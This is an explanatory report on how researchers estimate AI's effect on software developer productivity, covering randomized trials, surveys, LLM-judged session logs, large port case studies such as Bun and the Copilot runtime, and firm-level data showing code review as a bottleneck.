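Comparing developers with and without AI is unreliable if people in the group without it secretly use it. For *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), researchers sat in on every session to stop people without AI from consulting it on their phones, and still had to exclude one who used it. They also assigned people who had rarely or never used AI to the groups without it, so that everyone worked in a familiar way. That makes the behaviour more natural, but it also means the groups differed from the start, so a difference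 in speed could come from the people rather than the tool.

#### Comparing new AI with old AI

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the control group a weaker AI tool. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The researchers chose the chatbot partly because participants who are told not to use AI so often use it anyway. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a similar comparison, in which 20 experienced Copilot users solved tasks with both Copilot and an agent, in random order.

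Developers will accept an experiment that compares two AI tools more readily than one that makes some of them work without AI, but it measures only the gain from one tool over the other. If developers are 1.5 times as fast with an agent as with a chatbot, and 1.2 times as fast with a chatbot as without AI, they are 1.8 times as fast with an agent as without AI. Multiplying the gains this way works only if both comparisons cover the same tasks and similar people, and somebody still has to measure the chatbot against no AI.

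#### Randomizing people instead of tasks

An experiment could randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to keep particular tasks out of the study. Measuring their output over several weeks would also capture the benefit of running several agents at once, without anyone having to divide the hours between tasks. But METR expects even more developers to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI entirely.

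The design also needs many more participants. Cui and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft had 1,746 developers and a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. METR's first trial had a margin of less than 20 points with only sixteen developers, because it compared each person's tasks with other tasks by the same person. Microsoft's margin was wide partly because take-up of Copilot was low, but also because developers' output varies greatly from person to person and week to week.

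Even in 2023 it was hard to keep a control group. That April, Microsoft ended its trial earlier than planned because developers without Copilot had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access.

Researchers can instead look for people who don't yet use AI and give it to some of them. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports one such trial, begun in March 2026. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, access to its agent, Claude Code, for two months. After six months, those 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

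Some of the control group used AI too. For data analysis, 35% of them did, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering people a coding agent, not of using AI compared with no AI. It also doesn't apply to enthusiasts, whom the study deliberately excluded. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026, leaving fewer people to recruit. People who don't regularly use them are probably even rarer among professional developers.

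### Evidence from newer tools

Thomas searched for randomized studies of AI in software development in August 2026 and found only four. Three were by Cui and colleagues, Google and METR. The fourth followed 106 developers at a large software company for three weeks and found no measurable change in their output or time, although 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. The most recent tools in the four studies dated from the first half of 2025, before most developers had begun to use agents.

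The largest study of newer tools, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), is not randomized. It examined Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent early that year, and covered tens of thousands of engineers, according to a summary published by the company Larridin. Engineers who adopted the agents merged an estimated 24% more pull requests a day than they would have otherwise, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

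That interval is about half as wide as the one from Cui and colleagues, but it covers only uncertainty due to chance. If engineers adopted agents just as they started projects that needed many small changes, the number of their pull requests would have risen anyway, and a larger sample would not reveal the error.

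## Estimating how long the work would have taken without AI

Researchers who can't find developers willing to work without AI can still estimate how long the work would have taken without it. They can ask the people who did the work, have a language model judge from logs, or compare the time a finished project took with someone's estimate of how long it would have taken by hand. Each method relies on a judgement instead of a control group. If the estimated time without AI is twice the true time, the productivity multiplier will also be twice its true value.

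### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. It asked about both because Cadillac tasks can inflate the gain in speed. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x. For value, the median was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on which of three questions METR used:

- **Months:** how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
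- **Copies:** how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- **Fraction of the value:** how much of the value of their work they would still have produced without AI

Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer roughly "half" to the last. METR designed the questions to match, but the answers differed noticeably. Diminishing returns could explain the gap. A developer with only one month and no AI would do the most important half of the work first, and that half might provide 70% of the value. That developer's accurate answers would be "two months" to the first question, which gives 2x, and "70%" to the last, which gives 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43x.

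METR expected the copies question to produce larger answers than the months question, because several people have to coordinate and one person working for longer does not, but the answers were not clearly larger. Respondents may not have thought through what each question implied, and METR thinks they might have given lower figures after more thought.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027. METR notes that 1.3x is close to what the developers in its first trial expected in early 2025. But those developers were slower with AI, so the match suggests only that the two groups held similar beliefs. METR would like to survey the same people again to see whether they later report the gains they forecast, though this would still compare one belief with another.

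### Who answered, and how consistently

Only 87 of the 349 respondents were software engineers. Another 129 were academics or PhD students, 71 were researchers, and 48 were founders or managers. The medians therefore describe a mixture of technical jobs. METR found most participants through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have thought unusually hard about AI or held unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which probably brought in some people with less interest in the subject.

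To find careless answers, METR gave respondents points for contradictions, such as time spent on different activities that added up to 150% of the working week. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents, who each had more than five points. Only about a third had none. METR nevertheless calls the answers broadly consistent, because the value measures were moderately correlated and most of its main results hardly changed with a stricter or looser cutoff. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a person can overestimate AI's benefit in every answer.

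METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median respondent said 29% of that month's salary. This is consistent with a large perceived gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary. Employees also don't receive most of the value they create at work, so what they would personally pay doesn't show what AI is worth to their employer.

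METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They may have lowered their estimates because they know how far developers overestimated AI in the first trial. METR weakly favors this explanation and thinks the correction made their estimates more accurate. But the staff may also have corrected too far, or done work that AI helps less. The survey can't show which explanation is right because METR didn't measure anyone's output.

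### Seven people who claimed 10x

Seven respondents answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each one closely. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value, or at least that no work of such enormously greater value was publicly visible. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what their agents could do didn't match its own impression of the tools. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

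METR confirmed none of the seven claims, but it couldn't conclusively disprove any either, because much valuable work is private and the reviewers were comparing the answers with their own expectations. The result is still useful for interpreting claims of 10x, because in the one case where METR found a lot of extra work, the person had apparently counted that work as extra value.

For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they may judge the value of someone's work more impartially than the person who did it. They would also see costs that fall on colleagues, but they would still have to imagine what the team would have produced without AI.

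### A language model as the judge

To avoid relying on memory, a METR researcher used logs from the coding agent Claude Code. METR collected 5,305 sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The model GPT-4o summarised each session and kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results without AI. Each day's multiplier was this estimate divided by the time the person had spent working with the agent.

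GPT-5 had to count failed and abandoned work as zero and leave out work that existed only because of the agent, such as configuring it or correcting its trivial bugs. Without these rules, an agent that made mistakes and then fixed them would have appeared to save time twice.

To measure the person's time, the researcher divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once even if the person was active in several sessions, so running agents in parallel didn't inflate the hours. The measure is rough. If a developer types an instruction at 10:02, reads the agent's code without typing, and replies at 10:35, the method counts 20 minutes of the 33. That is too little if the developer was reading the whole time, and too much if they spent most of it on a break.

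| Person | Agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.32 | 26 | 11.62x |
| B | 1.52 | 4.05 | 19 | 6.34x |
| C | 1.40 | 3.87 | 18 | 5.08x |
| D | 1.17 | 1.98 | 11 | 3.90x |
| E | 1.19 | 2.99 | 20 | 3.33x |
| F | 1.26 | 3.19 | 20 | 3.15x |
| G | 1.05 | 1.26 | 11 | 2.11x |

The agent counts are averages and leave out the helper agents that an agent starts itself. The multipliers ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation.

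Person A stands out partly for how they worked. They wrote detailed plans, let agents run alone, sometimes for three hours or more, and often had over ten terminal sessions open. People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher multipliers, but seven people are too few to show that parallel agents caused the difference. The figures also imply that A produced about 3,400 hours' worth of work in January, or around 21 months at 160 hours a month. A reader who finds that implausible has reason to doubt either the judge's time estimates or the value of the extra work.

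### Checking the judge

The researcher compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one person estimated another eight sessions from the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, which is accurate enough to tell 1x from 10x or 100x, but not 3x from 5x.

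The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83. This shows that GPT-5 generally gave higher estimates for longer tasks, but the estimates could still have been too high or too low overall. Doubling every GPT-5 estimate would have left the correlation unchanged and doubled every multiplier. Nobody had done the 34 tasks without AI, so both sets of estimates could also be wrong in the same direction.

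In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5 gave a longer time than the person did. METR's researcher suggests several reasons. The staff were specialists in their tasks, so they would have been faster than a generic experienced engineer. GPT-5 also tended to treat a task as successful when the user closed the session without complaining. Because it judged each session separately, it could count the same work twice if the user gave up and started again in a new session.

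Several staff members also estimated their own daily speedup with Claude Code. Every answer was below the judge's estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. The gap may mean the judge was too generous, but it doesn't show which estimate was closer to the truth. Self-reports were too high in METR's first trial, though METR staff may be unusually cautious about such claims.

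Even a perfect judge would have measured only how much longer the tasks people gave to Claude Code would have taken by hand. Some of those were Cadillac tasks, and most staff spent part of the day on other work. The researcher therefore calls each multiplier a "soft upper bound" on the person's real productivity gain. The bound is soft because someone could have gained even more from AI outside Claude Code, though the researcher thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

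### From chat logs to the whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used a similar method on a much larger scale in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. They had Claude estimate how long a person would need to do each task alone, and compared this with how long the person and Claude had taken together. They wanted to know how much time AI saved because the number of tasks it helps with gives little information about their size. For example, a developer might use Claude for ten pull requests, nine of them small documentation changes and one a critical infrastructure change.

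*Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an analysis of 100,000 conversations. It reports that the tasks would take a person about 90 minutes and that people finished them "roughly 80% faster". This means 80% less time, so a 90-minute task took about 18 minutes, a speedup of about 5x.

To estimate the effect on the economy, Anthropic had to know how much work AI speeds up. METR summarises the calculation. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, when one weights the tasks by wages. The increase in output is then

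0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177,

which METR gives as around 17%. The logarithm comes from adding up many small improvements. If a task takes up 11% of the time, making it 1% faster raises total output by about 0.11%. The rule applies again to the next 1%, as long as the task still takes up 11% of the time, and repeating it until the task is five times as fast gives 0.11 × ln 5. This is the case in which the elasticity of substitution is 1.

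The exact multiplier is 5^0.11, or 1.19x. Over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, which matches the possible increase in annual productivity growth that the article reports. With the same inputs, the gain would be 10% if tasks were perfect complements, as in Amdahl's law, and 44% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 2.

The estimate also depends on Claude's judgement of time. Unlike METR, Anthropic could compare Claude's estimates with recorded working times on a set of software tasks, and it called their accuracy "promising". According to the METR transcript study, the correlation between estimated and recorded times was 0.46 to 0.48 on a logarithmic scale for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.67 for human estimates. Chat logs leave out any time people spend checking an answer after the conversation. If an 18-minute chat needed another 18 minutes of checking, the speedup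 would be 2.5x, and the same calculation would give a gain of about 10% instead of 17%.

### Why 5x on the queries may not mean 5x on the job

METR's main criticism is that Anthropic calculates as if the speedup on the requests it saw applied to the whole of each O*NET task. Each O*NET task is a group of smaller tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters" and other documents, and people probably shift what they ask Claude to do towards the parts that AI speeds up most.

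Suppose an assistant spends ten hours a week preparing documents. Before AI, nine of those hours went into documents that required asking colleagues for information, and one went into memos based on material the assistant already had. With Claude, the assistant writes memos five times as fast, but Claude doesn't help with the other documents. The assistant now writes many more memos and spends five hours on each kind of document.

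The assistant still spends ten hours on documents, and every conversation with Claude shows a 5x speedup, so Anthropic's method would treat all document preparation as five times as fast. But the original week's documents would now take nine hours and 12 minutes, a speedup of 1.09x. The extra memos may be useful, but the assistant had previously thought an hour's worth was enough. METR points out that with enough shifting of this kind, even a very large speedup on the observed tasks is consistent with a tiny gain in value.

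METR thinks Anthropic's result is more likely to overstate the gain in value than to be a lower bound, because of these shifts within groups. One might expect a lower bound, like uplift on old tasks, since Anthropic weighted the groups by how common they were before AI. Appel and colleagues (2026) later calculated bounds for different elasticities but, according to METR, still assumed the same speedup for every task in a group. Nobody has measured how large the shifts are, so the size of any overestimate is unknown.

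### Bun: half a million lines in eleven days

Multipliers estimated from large individual projects can be much higher than those from surveys or logs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and many memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler can often catch. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, did the port in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

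Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and then tried the process on three files. After that, up to 64 agents worked at once on the remaining files. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for mistakes. Sumner monitored the process, and when something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Willison (2026) called the rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

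Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux suite had more than 60,000 tests, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the Rust version once it passed the full suite on all six platforms, without skipping or deleting any tests. Users later found that it had broken 19 things that used to work, all of which the team fixed. In one case, a function was called inside a safety check. The call ran in every Zig build, but Rust removed such checks from release builds, which removed the call too.

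Sumner estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year. That is 1,095 engineer-days, counting weekends, against 11 for Sumner, so the multiplier is about 100x. In calendar time, it is 365 ÷ 11, or 33x. The multiplier also depends on when the project is considered finished. When Sumner published the account on July 8, the Rust version was still available only as a preview, and the team had spent the time since the merge on security reviews, testing and improvements. Counting one engineer's time over all 66 days would reduce the multiplier to 17x. However, some of the work after the merge went beyond the port, and it is unclear how much of it Sumner's one-year estimate includes.

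The gain per dollar was far smaller. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a developer, Sumner's 11 days cost about $5,500, and three engineers for a year would cost $540,000. Output per dollar would therefore have risen about 3.2x.

### GitHub: one engineer and a team

GitHub similarly ported the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a project of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

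GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Milan Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true "in a narrow sense". Toub led the port, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let other software use it. Jovanović also reports that the Rust version runs 3 to 21 times as fast as the old one, depending on how other programs connect to it, but those figures measure the software's speed rather than the developers' productivity.

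Toub estimated that the project would previously have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two", as Mark Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes him. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Toub put the cost at about $120,000 in AI use plus roughly three weeks of his own time. These figures allow very different multipliers. The table assumes a team of five, since "a whole team" doesn't specify a number, and the last row assumes that colleagues contributed ten weeks of work:

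| What is compared | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 52 to 104 weeks | 14.5 weeks | 3.6x to 7.2x |
| Working time, counting only Toub's three weeks | 260 to 520 weeks | 3 weeks | 87x to 173x |
| Working time, including colleagues | 260 to 520 weeks | 13 weeks | 20x to 40x |

A reader could therefore see anything from 3.6x to 173x for the same project, even if every number was reported accurately. The colleagues' hours affect the multiplier most, because Toub's own share was so small that each week others spent on the port lowers it considerably.

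### The team-year that nobody worked

Both accounts are good evidence of what happened with AI. The dates, costs and code changes are on record, and the software is in use. Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. The accounts show that an expert with many agents can port a very large program within days or months, which hardly seemed possible with the tools of early 2025. The estimates of how long the ports would have taken by hand are much less certain because no team did the same port without AI.

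Both estimates come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and GitHub sells the tool that Toub used. The estimates could still be right, since few people can judge the work better than someone who knows the code. Sumner's figure may be too low, because it would require three engineers to each port and debug about 780 lines every working day, assuming 230 working days a year. That is a demanding pace even for translating existing code.

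Engineers could produce a better estimate by porting a random sample of Bun's 1,448 Zig files by hand and recording their hours. Thirty files would contain about 11,000 lines on average and take a few weeks to port at that pace. The estimate would still leave out the time needed to make all the files work together, which may grow faster than the number of files. A team without AI might also have chosen a different project. Before testing the model, Sumner had planned to keep Bun in Zig and adopt stricter rules for handling memory.

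Ports are also unusually well suited to agents. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, while a new product has no existing version to check against. Agents can still miss undocumented and untested behaviour in the old program. Companies also have little reason to advertise a port that their agents failed to finish, so published accounts favour successes. A multiplier from one of these projects is therefore a poor forecast for the next piece of work, even for the same engineer.

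The time the work would have taken without AI also doesn't measure its value. Sumner says that Bun would never have done the port by hand, because it would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. If we take the estimate of three engineer-years at face value, Sumner had an uplift of 4x on new tasks for the whole year, even if AI didn't help on the other 354 days. But the port must have been worth less to Bun than the bug fixes and features it would have given up to do the port by hand, or Bun would have considered doing it that way.

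The AI's list price, $165,000, gives a rough lower limit on the port's value. If the port was worth that price, it was worth at least 11 months of an engineer's time at $15,000 a month, plus Sumner's 11 days. The upper limit is 36 engineer-months plus the loss from going a year without fixes and features. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because Anthropic may pay less than list price for its own model and also benefits from the publicity.

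## From more code to more finished software

Before customers can use new code, colleagues have to review it, someone has to merge it into the product, and the company has to release it. Even then, customers may not use it. Companies can easily count early-stage output, so many claims of 2x are based on lines of code or pull requests. In 2026, two large studies compared the gains at early and late stages, and both found smaller gains at the late stages.

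### What each count measures

Every common count of software output can rise without customers getting anything more:

| Count | What it records | How it can rise without more useful software |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text added or changed | AI writes longer code for the same function |
| Commits | Sets of changes saved together | Developers save more often |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | Developers split one change into several |
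| Closed issues | Tasks marked as done | The team describes its work in smaller tasks |
| Releases | Published versions | The team publishes the same work in smaller portions |
| Customer use | Downloads, ratings or active users | Advertising brings in users |

Lines of code are the weakest measure, because good work can reduce them. A developer who replaces 500 lines of repeated code with 50 has probably improved the program.

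Counting pull requests can overstate or understate how much more code developers produce. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave 18 of its engineers an AI reviewer, and their pull requests more than doubled, though they wrote no more code and only submitted it differently. But Jellyfish also found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average, which a count of pull requests would miss.

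Customer use is the measure closest to value, but it changes slowly and depends on much besides the developers' work. It is also a poor measure for internal tools, which may be valuable to a company even if only a dozen people use them.

The apparent gain can depend heavily on what is counted. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the analytics company GitClear that show roughly four times as much code for about 12% more delivered value. GitClear's Bill Harding attributes part of that 12% to stronger developers being more likely to use AI.

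### When review can't keep up

Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If AI doubles the number written to 20, the team can still review only 12, so its output rises 1.2x. Eight more changes join the review queue each week, and after ten weeks the queue holds 80, almost seven weeks of review work. Different people work on the stages at the same time, so the slowest stage limits output and Amdahl's law doesn't apply.

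The gain can disappear if the AI's code needs more correction. Suppose reviewers used to send back one change in eight and now send back one in four, and that each of these needs a second review that takes as long as the first. Before AI, the team's 10 changes needed 11.25 reviews, which was within its limit of 12. With AI, 12 reviews are enough for only 9.6 finished changes, so the team finishes slightly less than before even though it writes twice as much code.

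The team can do much better if the people who write code also help review it. Say a change took eight hours to write and takes two to review, and the team has 80 hours a week for writing and 24 for review. It used to finish 10 changes a week. AI cuts the writing time to four hours per change. If everyone can do both jobs, the team can use its 104 hours to write and review 17.3 changes, a gain of 1.73x. If each AI-written change takes three hours to review, the gain is 1.49x.

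### What happened at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish's records of about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover code, meetings, staff, AI use and tasks in trackers such as Jira, where teams list their work as "issues" and group them into larger projects called "epics". The researchers estimated separate effects for AI assistants (autocomplete and chatbots) and for agents.

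To illustrate their before-and-after comparison, suppose one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm waits until September. Between February and June, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 at the first firm and from 100 to 110 at the second. The first firm would presumably have reached 110 without agents, so the estimated effect is 20 pull requests a week.

Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which need not be related to a firm's growth. The method would overstate agents' effect on code if firms rushed to buy them just before a large project.

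Their August 2026 version gives these estimates:

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| All employees | No significant change | About zero; a fall of more than 2.9% is unlikely |
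| Engineers | No significant change | About zero; a fall of more than 13.8% is unlikely |

Resolved issues measure finished work better than pull requests do, because an issue counts as resolved only once the code is in use. Counting resolved issues would still understate the gain if developers had begun to take on larger ones. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using a machine-learning model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

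The estimates show that finished work grew less than code, but agents may still have increased it. They rule out agents raising finished work by more than 12%, and a 12% rise would be about half of the rise in pull requests. The estimates are averages over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so the gain per user was probably larger. But those engineers lower the figures for both code and finished work, so they don't explain the gap between the two.

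Chen and Stratton attribute the gap for agents to code review. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about their paper, average review time rose 49%, reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests they sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so reviewers were not simply reading more code in each one. The agents' code may have been worse, or reviewers may have become stricter. One junior engineer said in an interview that their company began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-written code after such code had caused outages. Only one person could give approval on the junior engineer's project, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A single interview can't show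 how common such rules are.

### Five more months of data

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026, from 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the estimated effects of agents are now larger. The estimated increases are 44% for lines of code, 35.7% for pull requests and 13.7% for resolved issues, though the increase in resolved issues is borderline significant. Assistants still had essentially no effect on resolved issues.

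The 13.7% is above the 12% that the August version treated as the upper limit. Newer agents may have helped more, or firms may have needed time to benefit from the ones they had. Changes in the set of firms could also explain part of the increase. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code. In the November estimates, resolved issues rose less than two fifths as much as pull requests.

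The update also measures waiting time and review time separately. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, as one would expect if reviewers had too much to do. Once a review began, it took 58.5% longer, which is consistent with worse code or stricter standards. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since every change sent back for correction adds to the queue.

### From lines of code to releases

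*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The three economists combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot and when.

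They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same month might have been using AI privately, which was much less likely a year before. For each pair, they then compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

To check for bias from developers adopting tools just as they get busy, the economists applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect, while developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, went on to make 23% more commits. Docker may have caused some of that increase, so the economists treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it still leaves a large effect of AI agents on commits.

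The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents finish a task alone.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
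| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | 1.3x |

Readers may also see the result reported as 300% more code and 30% more releases. The 30% is correct, but the paper has no 300% figure for code. The closest is a 290% rise in files changed, while commits rose 180% and lines of code about 1,630%. Pipeline Mag cites what appear to be revised figures from more than 500,000 developers: 240% for commits, 80% for projects and again 30% for releases.

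The last column adds the separate percentages. Autocomplete's effect comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the effects of agents come from people who adopted them in 2025. Many of the second group may already have used autocomplete, so one could argue for multiplying autocomplete's effect by the combined effect of agents. Commits would then rise to 1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34), or 3.3x, instead of 2.8x. Releases would rise to 1.33x instead of 1.3x, so the choice hardly changes the estimate for finished software.

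#### Whose percentage it is

The large percentages partly reflect people who had written little code before. Demirer and colleagues calculated each developer's percentage change and averaged the results. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, a 100% increase, and another goes from 100 to 110, a 10% increase. The average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112.

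With supervised agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active, so 1.6x is a better guide than the average of 2.1x for someone who already codes all day. Differences in who was measured also help explain why lines of code rose 741% in this study but only 30% in Chen and Stratton's, which averaged over whole firms, including staff who didn't use agents.

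The estimates for each stage also cover different developers. A percentage change in releases can only be calculated for developers who had at least one release beforehand, and most had none in the preceding weeks. Among people who adopted Claude Code, the estimate for commits covers 17,346 developers and the one for releases only 2,800. If people who regularly publish software gain less from AI, the drop in gains from commits to releases looks steeper than it would for any one person. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the economists found a similar pattern among developers at different levels of activity.

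Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but the estimated changes for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The tools attracted different people, so these results aren't a fair test of which tool is best.

#### How a gain shrinks at each stage

To explain the pattern, the economists model software as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

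(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε.

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the one before, and ε is again the elasticity of substitution, now between the previous stage's output and human effort. The values θ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results, so ρ = −3. The low elasticity means more code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it.

Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.28x. Applying the formula once predicts a 1.54x rise in files changed, and applying it again predicts a 1.30x rise in commits. After five steps, the formula predicts a 9.1% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. Even if autocomplete could write unlimited code, the predicted rise would be only about 9.5%.

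Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. If the model is roughly right, the agents must also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. The economists draw the same conclusion from the rises in files, commits and pull requests, which were also larger than the model predicts from extra code alone. They call the model highly stylized, and it assumes fixed human effort, so it leaves out the reorganization that helped the team in the earlier example.

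### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at how many new apps and browser extensions were released. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps partly reversed.

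Total use of the new apps did not rise. The economists added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total was roughly stable for Apple and Google Play and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may be poor, or worth little to anyone but their maker. But good apps could also go unnoticed because users have limited time to find and try new ones, and the economists can't tell the two explanations apart. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use or sell directly to other businesses, where a few customers can be worth more than thousands of downloads. The result is therefore better evidence about the increase in new apps than about the value of a professional developer's extra work.

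### Whether the gap will last

Firms have already begun to move people from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version of their paper that labour spent on coding fell 22.7% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on review rose 43.4%. Review still slowed down. Firms can't simply assign more people to review, because reviewers need to know the code, and someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews.

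Automating review is the more ambitious solution. Osmani reports that GitHub's AI reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews, and that agents take part in over a fifth of reviews on the site. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August version had used AI review tools by March 2026, but according to Pipeline Mag the tools were active on only 10.8% of pull requests. Since the firms had automated little of their reviewing, the slower reviews don't show that automation fails.

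Chen and Stratton simulated how review speed could affect software output. If coding keeps getting faster but review stays at its present pace, output reaches 1.58x its starting level by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output reaches 4.4x. These are model results that no one can yet check, but they show that a firm's future multiplier may depend more on review than on further gains in coding speed.

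Faster review helps only if it still catches mistakes. Woodruff points out that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and concludes that reviewers were stopping bad code. But bug reports are an incomplete measure of quality, and the study has no data on outages. A company that lets AI approve AI-written code could shorten its review queue immediately and discover the faults months later.

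Steps other than review can also limit how fast teams deliver software. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, security, compliance and release procedures. In the data it cites from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, activity increased greatly on code still in development but was flat or declining on the main version. If a company doubles its review capacity, one of these other steps may become the limit.

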